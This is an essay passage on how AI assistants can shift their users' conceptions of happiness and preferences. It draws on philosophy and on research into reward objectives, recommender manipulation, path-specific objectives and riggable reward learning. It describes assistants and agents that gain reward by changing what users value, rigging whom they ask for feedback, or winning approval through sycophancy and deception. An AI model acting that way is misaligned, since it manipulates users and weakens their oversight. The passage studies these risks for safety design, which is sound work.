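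### Old desires and unfamiliar lives

Parfit himself asked whether a man's past desire to be a poet gives him any reason to write poems now. The man had this desire when he was young, and it wasn't conditional on his continuing to have it. Now he is older and no longer wants to be a poet. Most people find it hard to believe that the old desire gives him a reason to write poems, however strong it was and however long it lasted.

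Parfit used this against theories on which a person has equal reason to fulfil all the desires of a lifetime, whenever they occur. These theories seem committed to counting the poet's old desire. If their supporters dismiss it because it is past, they allow timing to matter, and it is harder for them to insist that future desires count as much as present ones. They have a better answer when a desire rested on a value judgment that the person now rejects. He has then changed his mind, and has no more reason to fulfil the old desire than to act on any other opinion he has given up.

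This is a serious problem for the earlier anchor. If Mara has concluded that she overrated achievement, it is hard to see why her old view should determine how she spends her evenings. Defenders can reply that the assistant may have produced her conclusion, so one can't take it at face value. They can also distinguish what Mara has reason to do from what a helper owes her. The Russian's wife, for example, may be bound by a promise even if her husband no longer has any reason to give the land away. Another option, proposed by the philosopher Richard Pettigrew, is to give past selves some weight without letting them decide everything. But the poet's case makes it hard to justify giving the earlier conception sole authority merely because it came first.

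L. A. Paul (2014) argues in *Transformative Experience* that some experiences teach people what something is like, which they could not have learned any other way, and that some also change what people care about. Having a first child is her best-known example of both. Beforehand, a person can't properly judge what it will be like for her, and she may come to judge it by standards she doesn't yet have.

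Suppose Mara has a baby in August. Her January ratings don't include any evenings with a baby, but the learned concept will still score them, probably low, since there will be few pages and little sleep. Mara couldn't have given an informed rating in January, so the assistant would be holding her to a judgment she never made. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* draws a similar lesson from Paul and warns that anchoring people to their present values may prevent the experiences through which they grow. Paul suggests that people can approach such choices by asking whether they want to discover what the new life and their new preferences would be like. An assistant could ask Mara that in January, but it still wouldn't know from her answer how to score an evening in September.

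### How far an out-of-date picture holds a user back

The same paper contains a mathematical model of a milder problem, in which the assistant updates its picture of the user, but slowly. In the model, people's values change through exploration, the influence of others, learning from their circumstances, and the pull of an assistant that acts on its stored picture of them. A one-dimensional version without chance or social influence is enough to show the effect.

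Picture a line with absorption in work at one end and rest at the other. Let E be the position that would suit Mara's circumstances best. As she gets older and her back gets worse, E moves toward rest at a steady speed v. Let V be her own position and M the assistant's picture of it. They change as follows:

dV/dt = a(M − V) + w(E − V)

dM/dt = l(V − M)

Here w is how fast Mara learns from her circumstances, a is how strongly the assistant pulls her toward its picture of her, and l is how fast it updates that picture.

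Eventually all three move at speed v, with fixed distances between them. The picture moves at l times its distance from Mara, so it trails her by v/l. The assistant therefore pulls her back at a rate of av/l. To keep up, she has to learn at a rate of v + av/l, and since she learns at w times her distance from E, she ends up behind E by

(v/w)(1 + a/l).

With v = 0.01, w = 0.1, a = 0.2 and l = 0.05, the picture trails Mara by 0.2 and pulls her back by 0.04 per step. She therefore has to learn 0.05 per step, which she does only when she is 0.5 behind. Without the assistant, she would be 0.1 behind. The lag derived in the paper is v(a + l)/(lw), the same expression rearranged.

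Mara would have trouble noticing this, because the gap between her and the assistant's picture of her stays at 0.2 whether the pull is weak or strong. In the model, people use an assistant less when its picture of them is wrong, but with the paper's default settings, a gap of 0.2 would still leave her using it about 82% of the time. The assistant would seem to know her fairly well, even though both of them were out of step with her life.

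If the picture is fully frozen (l = 0), Mara moves at w/(a + w) of the speed of her circumstances, which is a third with these numbers. Her lag therefore grows for as long as her circumstances keep changing.

The paper's simulations add back chance and social influence, usually with 1,000 user-assistant pairs and values in 60 dimensions. As circumstances drifted, a stronger pull left users further from the values that suited them and worse off by the model's measure. After a sudden change in circumstances, users with strongly pulling assistants took longer to recover. In one test with an extreme change, users with a pull of 0.1 were at first far from the values that suited them but recovered quickly, while those with a pull of 0.5 stayed far from them and kept using their assistants heavily. Recovery was slowest when a strong pull was combined with slow updating, and faster updating removed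 much of the delay.

An extension lets social norms follow what people think. In the one-dimensional case, suppose norms respond at a rate of 0.1 and the other numbers stay as above. Compared with the speed that outside causes alone would produce, norms then change half as fast when nobody has an assistant and a sixth as fast when everybody has one.

All of these results assume that assistants pull people toward their stored pictures, and the size of that pull was chosen for the model, not measured. The model also assumes that people ought to be moving toward E. The paper concedes that this can be wrong, for example when a society is abandoning human rights, and that strong anchoring might then protect people. Likewise, if Mara's drift toward ease is bad for her, an assistant that holds her back is doing what defenders of the earlier anchor want.

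### Renewing the anchor

The most natural reply for defenders is to propose renewing the anchor at intervals, perhaps every January. The anchor would then take account of the baby and the bad back, and between renewals the assistant would still gain nothing directly from changing Mara's evaluations.

Carroll and colleagues work out an extreme version, in which the AI renews the anchor at every step. It plans using the person's current evaluations, takes one action, and then plans again using whatever evaluations the person now has. They note that this is essentially Everitt and colleagues' agent that ignores future corrections. The AI still pushes Derek into poetry, but it stops once he is unhappy there. It also respects Bob's change of mind if he happens to lose his beliefs. But as long as Bob is a believer, it keeps exposing him, because he wants that each time it checks. Checking more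 often doesn't help when the exposure is what keeps him wanting it.

*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* suggests a more flexible remedy, in which the pull weakens whenever the user's values lag behind her circumstances. In a simulation, this let users adapt after a sudden change, but the assistant's picture of their values stayed near the old ones and drew them back when the pull returned. Updating the picture faster while the pull was weak largely solved this. But in practice, developers would need to know how far Mara is from the values that suit her, and if they knew that, they would hardly need an anchor. The paper accepts that they would have to rely on indirect signals.

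Quick updating works in the model because users also learn from the world directly. If half of what Mara learns about her circumstances comes through the assistant and reflects its picture of her, her lag in the earlier example rises from 0.5 to 1.2. Even with instant updating, it would be 0.2, twice what it would be without the assistant. New ratings become less able to correct the assistant as it mediates more of what she sees of her own life.

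Renewal also makes accidental changes official. If the assistant changes Mara's mind by mistake in March, the next January renewal makes her new conception the anchor. With monthly renewals, this would happen in April.

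## The case for following what people mean now

From the standpoint of Mara's present self, nothing is wrong with a January renewal that makes her new conception official, because it only updates the assistant to match what she already means. She is the one living through these evenings. If she asks for music in December and the assistant brings up chapter four because she cared about it in January, it is overruling an adult on how to run her own life. Most people would call that paternalism if her brother did it, and loyalty to the earlier Mara wouldn't excuse him.

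By December she has also tried both ways of living. In January she had never had a month without strain, so her low opinion of such a month was partly a guess. But more experience doesn't always bring better judgment. Someone who becomes depressed also gains experience, and that is no reason to trust her new view that nothing is worth doing.

Following the present conception would also let Parfit's poet stop writing once he hates it.

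### How a life feels to the person leading it

The philosopher Krister Bykvist reaches a similar view through a puzzle in *Can Unstable Preferences Provide a Stable Standard of Well-Being?* (2010). Suppose you know that you will prefer being single if you marry, and being married if you stay single. Bykvist argues that in this case two plausible principles threaten to contradict each other. One is that your desires determine what is good for you, and the other is that you must prefer what is better for you.

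You might prefer the single life whenever you are married, and marriage whenever you are single. If the better life for you must be the one you prefer, then neither life can be better, because you don't prefer either one while you are living it. The two lives can't be equally good either, because then you would have to be indifferent between them, and you never are.

Bykvist concludes that how good a life is for you depends on how you feel about it while leading it, and not on how you would have felt about it if you had never led it. He also accepts that a life can be better for you even if you wouldn't rank it higher while leading it. In an invented example, you would give marriage a 6 and the single life an 8 if you were married, and marriage a 5 and the single life a 3 if you were single. Only the 6 and the 3 count, so marriage is better for you, even though you would prefer the single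 life while married.

By this standard, the soothed life is better for Mara than the supported one. In the ten-session example, she rates a soothing session 9 once she has her second conception of happiness, and a supporting session 5 if she keeps her first. Her January rating of −4 for soothing counts only for the one session she had while she still held her first conception.

This verdict depends on comparing a 9 from one life with a 5 from another, which is doubtful if she has also changed how she uses the scale. And Bykvist asks only which life is better for a person, which leaves open whether anyone else may steer her into it.

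### Values that people grow into

Suppose Mara did join the choir. For the first few months she went mainly for the company and counted the minutes until the break. A year later she loves the music, and she thinks that in January she had no idea what it was worth.

Agnes Callard gives an account of such changes in *The Problem of Self-Creation*, a chapter of her book *Aspiration* (2018). She begins with a dilemma adapted from the philosopher Galen Strawson. If Mara's love of music follows from values she already had, she hasn't created anything new in herself, but if it has no rational connection to them, it happened to her and wasn't something she did.

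Callard thinks the dilemma arises because philosophers usually let the earlier self set the standard for the later one, for instance through a resolution that works like a promise. She argues that in *aspiration* the later self sets the standard, and the earlier self tries to live up to it. Her example is a concertgoer who pinches herself to stay awake. The pinching is a sign that she doesn't appreciate the music, and it makes sense only as a step toward listening without needing to pinch herself. In *Proleptic Reasons*, Callard calls such a person's reason for acting "proleptic". The person knows that her appreciation of the music is defective and feels the need to improve it.

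This is probably the best argument for letting a later conception of happiness overrule an earlier one. An assistant that scored choir practice by Mara's January standards would be relying on a beginner's judgment of what singing is worth.

But Callard's account doesn't cover every change that someone later approves of. She says that parents, teachers and lovers can help an aspirant but typically can't do the work for her, and that the aspirant relies on them less and less, like a child learning to ride a bicycle. In an interview summarised in 18Forty's *How to change ourselves and our lives*, she adds that trying to value something counts as aspiration only if it is actually valuable. Mara worked at the choir but never at coming to value ease, and she relies on the assistant at least as heavily in December as she did in March. Her approval is equally sincere in both cases, so it can't distinguish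 them.

### Contentment that comes from adapting

Elster's fox changed his mind about grapes he already wanted. Bruckner's *In Defense of Adaptive Preferences* also considers preferences that people first form in response to what is available. Someone who grows up far from the sea may come to love hiking and never think about sailing. It would be odd to call her love of hiking suspect for that reason, and if we rejected every preference with such a history, we would have few left.

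According to Elizabeth Harman's *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning* (2009), Elizabeth Barnes (2009) criticises the view that a deaf person who prefers her life to a hearing one has sour grapes, meaning that she thinks a worse option is better because she can't escape it. Dismissing what deaf people say about their lives on these grounds assumes that a deaf life is worse. The same caution applies to patients who report a good quality of life after a serious illness, and to Mara. Anyone who calls her contentment sour grapes is assuming that ease is worse than progress, which is the point in dispute.

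*The Irrationality of Adaptive Preferences* argues that some adaptive preferences are irrational because people change the meaning of the reasons that support them. This gives us a ground for suspicion that doesn't require ranking the options. Mara may be doing this when she says she prefers easy evenings because they make her happy. Her reason is false if "happy" means what it did in January, and if it means what it did in December, she is saying little more than that easy evenings are easy.

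### Scoring each evening or the whole year

Over a period of time, "what she means now" can refer to more than one conception. An assistant can score each evening by the conception Mara has that evening, which is the real-time objective. It can also score the whole year by the conception she has at the end, which Carroll and colleagues call the *final-reward objective*. This objective adds up R_θ_H over all H steps, where θ_H is the person's cognitive state after the last step. The rationale is that people generally refine their evaluations over time, so they judge a period best when looking back.

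The real-time and final-reward objectives can give very different results. If Mara dislikes every evening until Christmas and then decides that it was all worthwhile, the year goes badly by the first and well by the second. People accept both kinds of judgment in everyday life. They say a hard training course was worth it, and they also say nobody should have to be miserable for a year to be told it was worth it.

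The final-reward objective gives an assistant much more freedom to influence people. In the ten-session example, ten supporting sessions still score 50, because Mara keeps her first conception of happiness to the end. Ten soothing sessions score 90 instead of 77, because she rescores the first session at 9.

| Number of sessions | Real-time: supporting | Real-time: soothing | Final-reward: supporting | Final-reward: soothing |
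|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | −4 | 5 | 9 |
| 3 | 15 | 14 | 15 | 27 |
| 10 | 50 | 77 | 50 | 90 |

Soothing now improves the assistant's score from the first session instead of the fourth, and lowering its score under Mara's first conception of happiness no longer makes any difference. Even if Mara had found the idea of such an evening repulsive in January, the assistant would lose no points.

Carroll and colleagues find the same thing in Bob's case. Bob scores exposure to conspiracy theories at −100 before he believes them and at 100 afterwards. The real-time objective favours exposing him only when the horizon is longer than two steps, whereas the final-reward objective favours it even when the horizon is one step. Carroll and colleagues describe the final-reward objective as "carte blanche" for influence.

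### Feedback that people give afterwards

Developers commonly train chatbots by *reinforcement learning from human feedback*. People compare responses and pick the better one, and the developers train the chatbot to produce responses like the ones people pick. Carroll and colleagues liken this to the final-reward objective, because people pick a response after reading it. If the response flatters them, sounds authoritative or hides a mistake, it has already influenced them by the time they judge it. Carroll and colleagues argue that, without special measures, such training may lead a chatbot to win people over by any available means, which could help explain why some chatbots are sycophantic or deceptive.

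The resemblance is only partial. A single response might change a rater's mood or convince her of something false, but is unlikely to change what she means by happiness. The rater is also often a paid worker rather than the person who will use the assistant over time. And if the developers train against a model of people's choices that they built last year, their training is closer to the initial-reward objective. The same training can therefore judge each response by what a rater thinks after reading it, while still relying on what people meant by happiness a year ago.

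The longer the period people rate, the closer the resemblance to the final-reward objective. If the company asked Mara every December to rate the past year as a whole, and trained the assistant to raise that rating, it would be using something very close to that objective. Replacing the nightly rating screen with an annual survey would remove the only scores Mara gives in January, even though the survey seems more thoughtful.

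### Approval that the influence produced

If we judge an influence by the conception of happiness people hold afterwards, then any influence that makes them approve of it is justified. In *Transforming Others* (2015), the philosopher Dana Howard takes an example from the journalist A. J. Liebling. One of the last of the Fratellini family of clowns explained on Paris television why there were so few good young clowns. He said that when he was a child his father, "bless him", had broken his legs so that he would walk comically, and that some people now disapproved of that sort of thing.

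Howard discusses a principle that might have excused the father. Gerald Dworkin proposed that parents may restrict their children based on *future-oriented consent*, a wager that the children will one day see that the restriction was wise. John Rawls described a case that counts against relying on this alone. A psychiatrist gives a patient a treatment that makes her abandon a philosophical belief, and she later endorses both her new belief and the treatment. Rawls thought that her endorsement was irrelevant to whether the psychiatrist was justified. The psychiatrist defends the treatment by saying that she will be glad of it, but he can explain why she will be glad only by pointing to the treatment itself.

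Howard thinks Rawls reaches a conclusion too quickly, because every value has some cause. A child who dreads piano lessons may come to love playing, and she can give reasons for loving it that don't mention her parents. Likewise, Mara can explain what she likes about an easy evening without mentioning the assistant. So the fact that the assistant caused her approval isn't enough to dismiss it.

### "I'll be glad I did it"

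Harman's work helps to locate the mistake. She starts with an ordinary case in which she is deciding one evening whether to work on a paper or go to a film. She realises that if she works she will be glad of it tomorrow, and concludes that she should work. This seems to be good reasoning. But suppose she could take a drug that would lead her to make terrible choices and be happy with them. Although she would be glad she took it, that gives her no reason to take it.

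The drug is easy to rule out because the gladness it produces is unreasonable. Harman is more interested in cases where people are glad for good reasons and see their situation accurately. In one case, a fourteen-year-old girl is thinking of having a child. If she does, she will love the child and won't wish she had waited, even if she recognises that her life would have gone better if she had. Harman thinks this later preference is entirely reasonable, but that the girl should still wait.

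The faulty inference relies on a principle that Harman calls *Reflection for Desires*. Under this principle, if you reasonably expect to have a reasonable preference later, and to be in at least as good a position to judge, you should have that preference now. The corresponding principle for beliefs is more plausible because in forming beliefs you always aim at the truth, which doesn't change. You can therefore treat a better-informed future self as an expert. Preferences can also depend on attachments, and the girl is not yet attached to a child who doesn't exist.

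Harman also gives a counterexample to a version of the inference that compares how glad a person would be after each choice. Mary has four children and is barely making ends meet. A fifth would leave them all considerably worse off, so she shouldn't have another. If she doesn't, she will be mildly glad that she was prudent, but if she does, she will love the child and find the thought of its not existing unbearable. Harman explains that prudence doesn't arouse the passion that love does. Objectives that add up approval are therefore risky, since the option people will approve of most strongly may be the one they should have avoided.

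Another of Harman's cases is closer to Mara's. Harman imagines joining the Army Reserves in peacetime. She doesn't mind being what others would call lazy, and she likes her tendency to challenge authority. The army would make her tougher and more respectful of authority, and she would come to value these changes. Harman argues that expecting to value them doesn't show that she should join. She lists several facts that undermine such reasoning, including an inability to identify with the person one would otherwise have become. In December, Mara may find it hard to imagine wanting to be a woman who translated until midnight. Her gladness can be reasonable and still be poor evidence that the assistant was right to soothe her.

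Harman and Howard disagree about where the burden of proof lies. For Harman, the fact that you will be glad you did something is typically a good reason to think you should do it, unless something defeats that reason. Howard thinks future gladness proves nothing without further support, and she would compare the attitudes a person would have in every relevant future. If the assistant had supported Mara, she would presumably have been glad of that too, so her gladness about being soothed doesn't favour either course. In the clown's case, the father's choice also removed many of his son's options, so we may be unable to tell the son's pride from making the best of what was left.

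Howard's rule seems the safer one for an assistant like Mara's. Harman's evening of work is a good case because the evening will go better if she works, which is both why working is the right choice and why she will be glad of it later. Training an assistant to produce gladness weakens this connection because it favours anything that makes people glad, whether or not it makes their lives better.

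All of this concerns decisions made before the change. The mother who had her child at fourteen is right to be glad to have him now, and nobody should treat her as if she were still deciding whether to conceive. One can consistently think that the assistant was wrong to soothe Mara in the spring and that it should play the music when she asks for it in December.

### What the replies give up

Defenders of the present conception could refuse to count approval produced by deception, which would deal with some of the worst cases. If Alice's assistant falsely told her that her diet was fine, her satisfaction wouldn't count in the assistant's favour. But if it changed the subject whenever she worried, it may not have deceived her, and Mara's assistant may not have deceived anyone either. Defenders who make this reply also give up the idea that the present person has final authority, because somebody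 else now has to decide which of her approvals are genuine.

They could instead require that people still approve once they are fully informed. Someone would show Mara her January ratings, the unfinished chapters, and a record of what the assistant did and how its training rewarded it. If she still thought that happiness was the absence of strain, her view would count. This test is more demanding, but it replaces what she means now with what she would mean if she knew more. Unless someone informs her, the assistant has to guess what an informed Mara would want, and it will overrule the real Mara wherever the two disagree. The objection to paternalism then applies to this view as well.

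Full information is also too weak a test. The old clown knew exactly what his father had done, and the young mother has no false beliefs to correct. Both approve even when fully informed, because their approval rests on who they have become and whom they love. A test that rules out what the clown's father did must consider how the change came about, such as whether the son had any say in it.

The most modest reply is that Mara's present conception of happiness governs only how the assistant should treat her from now on. It doesn't settle whether the assistant's earlier influence was acceptable. This keeps the strongest part of the view, its respect for Mara as she is now, but leaves unanswered whether the assistant has made her happier over the year.

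It also restricts how developers can build the assistant. The assistant would have no reason to shape her later approval only if it acted on her present conception without planning for later ones, like the design that renews its anchor at every step. Even that design maintains an influence that has already taken effect, as Bob's case showed.

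## The case for what people would have meant without the AI

Suppose Mara would have lost interest in the book even without an assistant. Her back was getting worse and the publisher had stopped answering her emails, so by summer she would have wanted easier evenings anyway. An assistant that holds her to her January conception of happiness ignores that change. One that follows her latest ratings accounts for it, but would do the same for a change it had caused. The third proposal is to update the conception of happiness the assistant uses, but only as Mara's own would have changed without the assistant.

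This view keeps the best part of each of the other two, and its reasoning is familiar. When a court compensates an injured pianist, it asks how her career would have gone without the accident, and doesn't assume she would have stayed at the level she had reached by then.

### Scoring by the course she would have taken

Carroll and colleagues express the idea in their dynamic-reward model as the *natural-shifts objective*. For each evening, it takes the conceptions Mara might have had by then if the system had done nothing, and scores the evening by each of them in proportion to its probability. The assistant maximises the expected value of

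Σ_t Σ_θ P(θ_t = θ | π_noop) R_θ(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}),

where π_noop is the policy of doing nothing, s_t is the situation at step t and a_t is what the assistant does.

In the ten-session example, a supporting session is worth 5 by Mara's first conception and 2 by her second, and a soothing session is worth −4 by the first and 9 by the second. Suppose she would have reached the second conception by herself after five sessions, and that supporting her doesn't affect this. The natural-shifts objective scores the first five sessions by the first conception and the last five by the second, so the best policy is to support her for the first five and soothe her for the last five, for a total of 25 + 45 = 70.

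| Policy | Real-time objective | Natural-shifts objective |
|---|---|---|
| Support for ten sessions | 35 | 35 |
| Soothe for ten sessions | 77 | 25 |
| Support for five, then soothe for five | 70 | 70 |

The real-time objective still favours soothing her from the start, because it gains 7 points by bringing forward a change that was coming anyway.

In practice, nobody would know when Mara would have changed without the assistant. If p is the probability that she would have changed by a given evening, supporting her is worth 5 − 3p and soothing her is worth −4 + 13p. The assistant should switch to soothing once p exceeds 9/16, or about 56%. A mistake in this forecast would be hard to catch. If the developers wrongly expect her to change after two sessions, the assistant soothes her in the third, which immediately moves her to the second conception, so anyone who checks will find that she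 changed as predicted.

The *constrained objective* is stricter. It maximises the real-time total, but only among policies that leave the probability of every course her evaluations could take exactly as it would have been without the assistant. In Mara's case, it rules out early soothing and picks the same policy as before, with the same 70 points. The two objectives differ if supporting her also changes her. If good progress would keep her devoted to the book past the fifth session, the natural-shifts objective still allows the assistant to help her at the start, but the constrained objective rules this out because the help would delay her change of mind. In most of Carroll and colleagues' examples, doing nothing is the only optimal policy under the constrained objective.

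The natural-shifts objective errs in the other direction. Derek, the reluctant poet, would have kept his ambition if the assistant had left him alone, so the best policy under this objective is again to push him into a life he will hate. The objective also favours endless clickbait, because it scores every misleading headline as a reader would who had seen only ordinary news and still trusted the feed. Mara's assistant could likewise praise one weak chapter after another, since without an assistant she would never have learned to discount its praise.

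### Estimating a change that never happened

Developers can't observe what Mara would have come to mean by happiness without the AI. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) presents a way to estimate how users' preferences would change without a given recommender system, ideally before a company releases it.

Developers train a neural network on records of what earlier recommenders showed each user and what the user picked. To predict the next pick, the network estimates the user's current preferences, and a fixed formula converts that estimate into a probability for each item on the list. Because the records contain only lists and picks, the network can predict well only by learning how preferences change. To forecast the effect of a new recommender, the developers let it propose a list, sample a pick from the network,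 add both to the user's history and repeat. A variant, which is the relevant one for Mara in December, infers from a user's later picks what she wanted at the start, and then simulates how her preferences would have developed under a different recommender.

The developers also need a natural course to compare with. Ideally, it would be that of someone who could see all the content and choose freely among it. No such user exists, so Carroll and colleagues substituted a user whose recommender recommends content at random. To measure how far a recommender has moved someone from the natural course, they calculate the value of her picks under her current preferences and subtract the value of the same picks under the preferences she would have had. A large difference means that the picks mainly satisfy preferences the recommender helped to produce.

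They tested this on simulated users, because nobody can check estimates of real people's preferences against the truth. Each user's preference was a direction on a circle, starting at around 130 degrees. Following a model from economics, users drifted toward preferences that promised them more enjoyable content. In two regions of the circle, users chose content less randomly, so a recommender could raise engagement by moving them there. After training on 7,500 histories of ten steps each, the network estimated preferences almost as well as an exact calculation that used the true rules for how preferences change. It also predicted how preferences would move under the random recommender, for which it had no training data.

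A recommender trained for long-term engagement moved users' preferences far from where they had started and clustered them in one region. One trained for short-term engagement did the same to a lesser degree. To discourage this, the researchers added two scores to the training objective, with the same weight as engagement. One rated users' choices by their initial preferences, and the other rated them by their natural preferences.

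| Recommender | Value by actual preferences | Value by initial preferences | Value by natural preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Short-sighted, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Long-term, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

With the penalty, the long-term recommender lost about 30% of its engagement and kept users much closer to both comparison courses. It trained on the added scores, so its good results on them are unsurprising. The size of the loss of engagement is more informative, and so is a second test in which the recommender trained only on the network's simulated users. Under the true rules, the penalised version's three scores then added up to 15.52, compared with 3.36 for the unpenalised version. The network's estimates ranked the two correctly but gave the unpenalised version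 7.17, more than twice its true total. That is a problem for a safety check, because the overestimate makes the unpenalised version look safer than it is.

The experiment supports the third view less directly than it might seem. Half of the penalty held users to their initial preferences, and the penalised long-term recommender served those better than the natural ones. The researchers also designed the simulation so that manipulation would be rewarded, and they acknowledge that real people's preferences change in more complicated ways. Preferences among items on a list are also very different from a conception of happiness. The method requires a formula that links what people want to what they pick, and it's not obvious what that formula would be for Mara's idea of a good day.

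### Ignoring one route to the reward

Soothing can raise Mara's ratings either by giving her a pleasant evening or by changing what she counts as one. In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) propose training a system to count only the first effect.

They call a part of the world *delicate* if it is hard to say what we want for it and easy to do harm by deliberately acting on it. People's preferences are their standard example. The designers draw a diagram of what affects what, and mark every path that runs from the system's action through the delicate part to the system's reward. A *path-specific objective* leaves out effects along those paths. To compute it, the designers work out how the evening would go if the assistant soothed Mara but her conception of happiness developed as it would have under some default action. The assistant then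 has no reason to change her conception or to keep it constant, so it won't resist if she changes her mind.

A toy example shows the resulting behaviour. A robot wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. It earns 1 point by going the long way round and 10 by going the short way, but a person is standing on the short path and the robot would have to push them into the river to get past. An ordinary agent pushes them in. With a path-specific objective, the robot calculates as though the person will stay on the path whatever it does, so pushing them gains it nothing and it takes the long way. If the person ends up in the river by accident, however, the robot takes the short way.

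Farquhar and colleagues describe three ways to estimate the default course. The most principled is to simulate what would happen under a trusted policy. A rougher way is to use a rule for how the delicate part usually develops, and the roughest is to assume that it doesn't change, as when developers freeze a model of someone's preferences. Holding Mara to her January conception is therefore a special case of the third view, in which the developers assume that her conception wouldn't have changed without the AI.

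After an accident, the robot forecasts from the world as it now is, with the person already in the water. If the assistant forecast this way after soothing Mara by mistake in the first session, it would go on soothing her, like an assistant that renews its anchor at every step. This does too little to correct the mistake. The natural-shifts objective keeps to the course she would have taken from the beginning, so the assistant would support her through sessions two to five. By her current standards, each of those sessions would earn 2 points instead of the 9 from soothing, so the assistant's mistake would leave her 28 points worse off for the sake of standards she no longer holds.

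Removing the incentive may not prevent the change. In a simulated recommender that Farquhar and colleagues took from Krueger and colleagues, people become more interested in whatever topics they see. All three ways of setting the default slowed the drift in preferences with little loss of accuracy, but none stopped it, because an accurate recommender keeps showing people the same topics, which is enough to change their preferences. Even random recommendations caused some drift, so a random recommender is an imperfect stand-in for having none.

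For this reason, Farquhar and colleagues say their approach is safe only if the delicate part is also *stable*, meaning that actions not aimed at it are unlikely to harm it. They compare this to a puzzle box that opens if you press the right spots but survives being used as a mallet. They suggest that political views might be fairly stable, because people already meet influences from many directions. Mara's conception of happiness seems less likely to be stable, because she discusses it every evening with a single assistant. The idiom-finder changed her idea of a good day just by being quick, without being aimed at it.

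The objective is also hard to measure. It combines an evening on which the assistant soothed Mara with the state of mind she would have had if it hadn't. No experiment can produce that combination beyond a single step, so developers have to rely on a simulation or on extra assumptions about cause and effect.

### Which parent to ask

So far, the developers have supplied the natural course. An assistant could instead learn its goal by asking Mara as it goes along. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) examines what can go wrong when a system learns its goal while pursuing it.

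Their main example is a child who asks a parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and adopts whichever answer comes first. Success as a banker is easy and worth 10 points, while success as a doctor is worth 1. If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", it can choose its goal by choosing which parent to ask. This learning process is *riggable*, because the learner's actions affect which goal it can expect to end up with. Riggable learning can be wasteful. If asking the mother loses the child a point whichever career is right, the child will still ask her, because the 9 points left are more than the 1 it would get by asking the father.

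Now suppose the parents are certain to agree, but the child doesn't know what their answer will be. Asking either one reveals a fact that was already settled. This is *uninfluenceable learning*, in which the goal depends only on facts that the learner's actions can't change.

A process that is *unriggable* but still open to influence falls between the two. Suppose each parent is equally likely to give either answer, independently of the other. The child has an even chance of each career whichever parent it asks, so it can't push the result in one direction on average. But if the parents disagree, the choice of parent still decides the career.

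A chess example shows why fixing the odds of each goal doesn't stop an agent from manipulating its goal. A coin toss decides whether the agent plays white or black, and its goal is for its own side to win. Before the toss, it can swap the goals, so that it will want black to win if it plays white, and white to win if it plays black. The process is unriggable, because the chance that the agent ends up wanting white to win is one half whether or not it swaps. The agent still swaps, because losing a chess game on purpose is much easier than winning one.

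Armstrong and colleagues use the same idea as the third view to show how to make any learning process uninfluenceable. An agent told to maximise whatever goal someone writes in an envelope in an hour's time can write the goal itself. If it is told instead to maximise the goal that person *would have* written had the agent stayed switched off, it can still write in the envelope, but it learns nothing by doing so about what would otherwise have been there. For Mara's assistant, the equivalent goal is the ratings she would have given if the company had never switched it on.

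They tested this in a small grid. The agent starts one square from the father and two from the mother, with money to the north and a stethoscope to the south, and each move subtracts 0.1 from its reward. The counterfactual agent's goal is whatever it would have learned by walking straight to the mother, so her answer is the standard for scoring both agents.

| What the agent believes | What the ordinary agent does | Its true score | Counterfactual agent's score |
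|---|---|---|---|
| The mother will say "banker", the father "doctor" | Asks the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both will say "doctor" | Asks nobody and takes the money | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four pairs of answers are equally likely | Asks the father, who is nearer | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| They agree, but either answer is possible | Asks the father | 5.2 | 5.2 |

The second row is the most worrying. The ordinary agent avoids asking because it can predict that the answer would commit it to the less rewarding career. Mara's assistant could likewise delay the rating screen on evenings when she is likely to say something inconvenient. It could also choose when to ask, since Mara may answer differently after an hour of music than after an hour with chapter four, much as the two parents may give different answers.

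This solution has a considerable drawback. Armstrong and colleagues say that a process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. An uninfluenceable process therefore requires the developers to settle a great deal in advance, including what counts as asking and whom to ask. If Mara told the assistant in June that it had misunderstood her, her complaint would count only as evidence of what she would have said without the assistant.

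A goal that the assistant can't influence doesn't protect Mara herself either. As with a frozen target, the assistant may still gain by changing her, for example by making her anxious about her deadline.

### What counts as doing nothing

All these proposals need a description of the world without the system. For social media feeds, Carroll and colleagues list several comparisons that researchers have used: a feed in reverse order of posting, a different recommender, random recommendations, and no platform at all. Mara's case also has several, since without this assistant she might have used a rival company's, one that only looks up idioms, or a notebook.

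The choice gets harder once most people use AI. Suppose the developers imagine switching off only Mara's assistant. Her sister, her editor and her physiotherapist still have theirs, and if those assistants have taught them to value ease, Mara will pick up some of that from them. The comparison counts this influence as part of what she would have meant without the AI. If every company reasons this way, each treats the other companies' influence as background, and a whole town can come to mean something new by happiness while each assistant appears to have changed very little.

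The developers could instead imagine what people would have meant by happiness in a world without AI. But the records from before AI get older every year, and the people who still live without it are probably unusual in other ways. Asking users to give up their assistants for a month would help a little, although someone who stops after two years differs from someone who never started.

Defenders can reply that they don't need one exact baseline. Developers could run several comparisons, and if Mara's new conception departs from all of them in the same direction, it doesn't much matter which one is right. If the comparisons disagree, the developers can't tell how the assistant is affecting her, which is a reason to limit what it does. Carroll and colleagues similarly argue that difficulty in specifying the baseline calls for more caution about influence. This seems a fair answer for one assistant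 and one user, but it doesn't help much with the town, where any comparison that leaves the other assistants running will miss most of the change.

### Good influence and bad natural change

People often use a system because they want it to change them. Carroll and colleagues mention teaching assistants and therapy chatbots, whose main purpose may be to influence their users. They also describe Diana, who has an AI personal trainer. When she is tired, she doesn't want it to nudge her, but if it does, she becomes energetic and is in favour of being nudged. Without the trainer she would have stayed tired, so under both the natural-shifts and the constrained objective, it should not nudge her.

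The natural-shifts objective allows teaching. If the Mara who never had an assistant would have wanted to learn Italian, the assistant can teach her Italian and score well. But the objective gives no credit for value that a person can see only after being taught. It would score a year in the choir by the standards of a Mara who never joined, and Callard's concertgoer would get no further than pinching herself. The constrained objective is stricter and would forbid even the Italian lessons if they changed what Mara cares about.

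Defenders could make an exception for influence that people ask for, such as Mara's singing lessons. That is sensible, but it makes the lessons acceptable because Mara chose them, regardless of what she would have meant by happiness without them.

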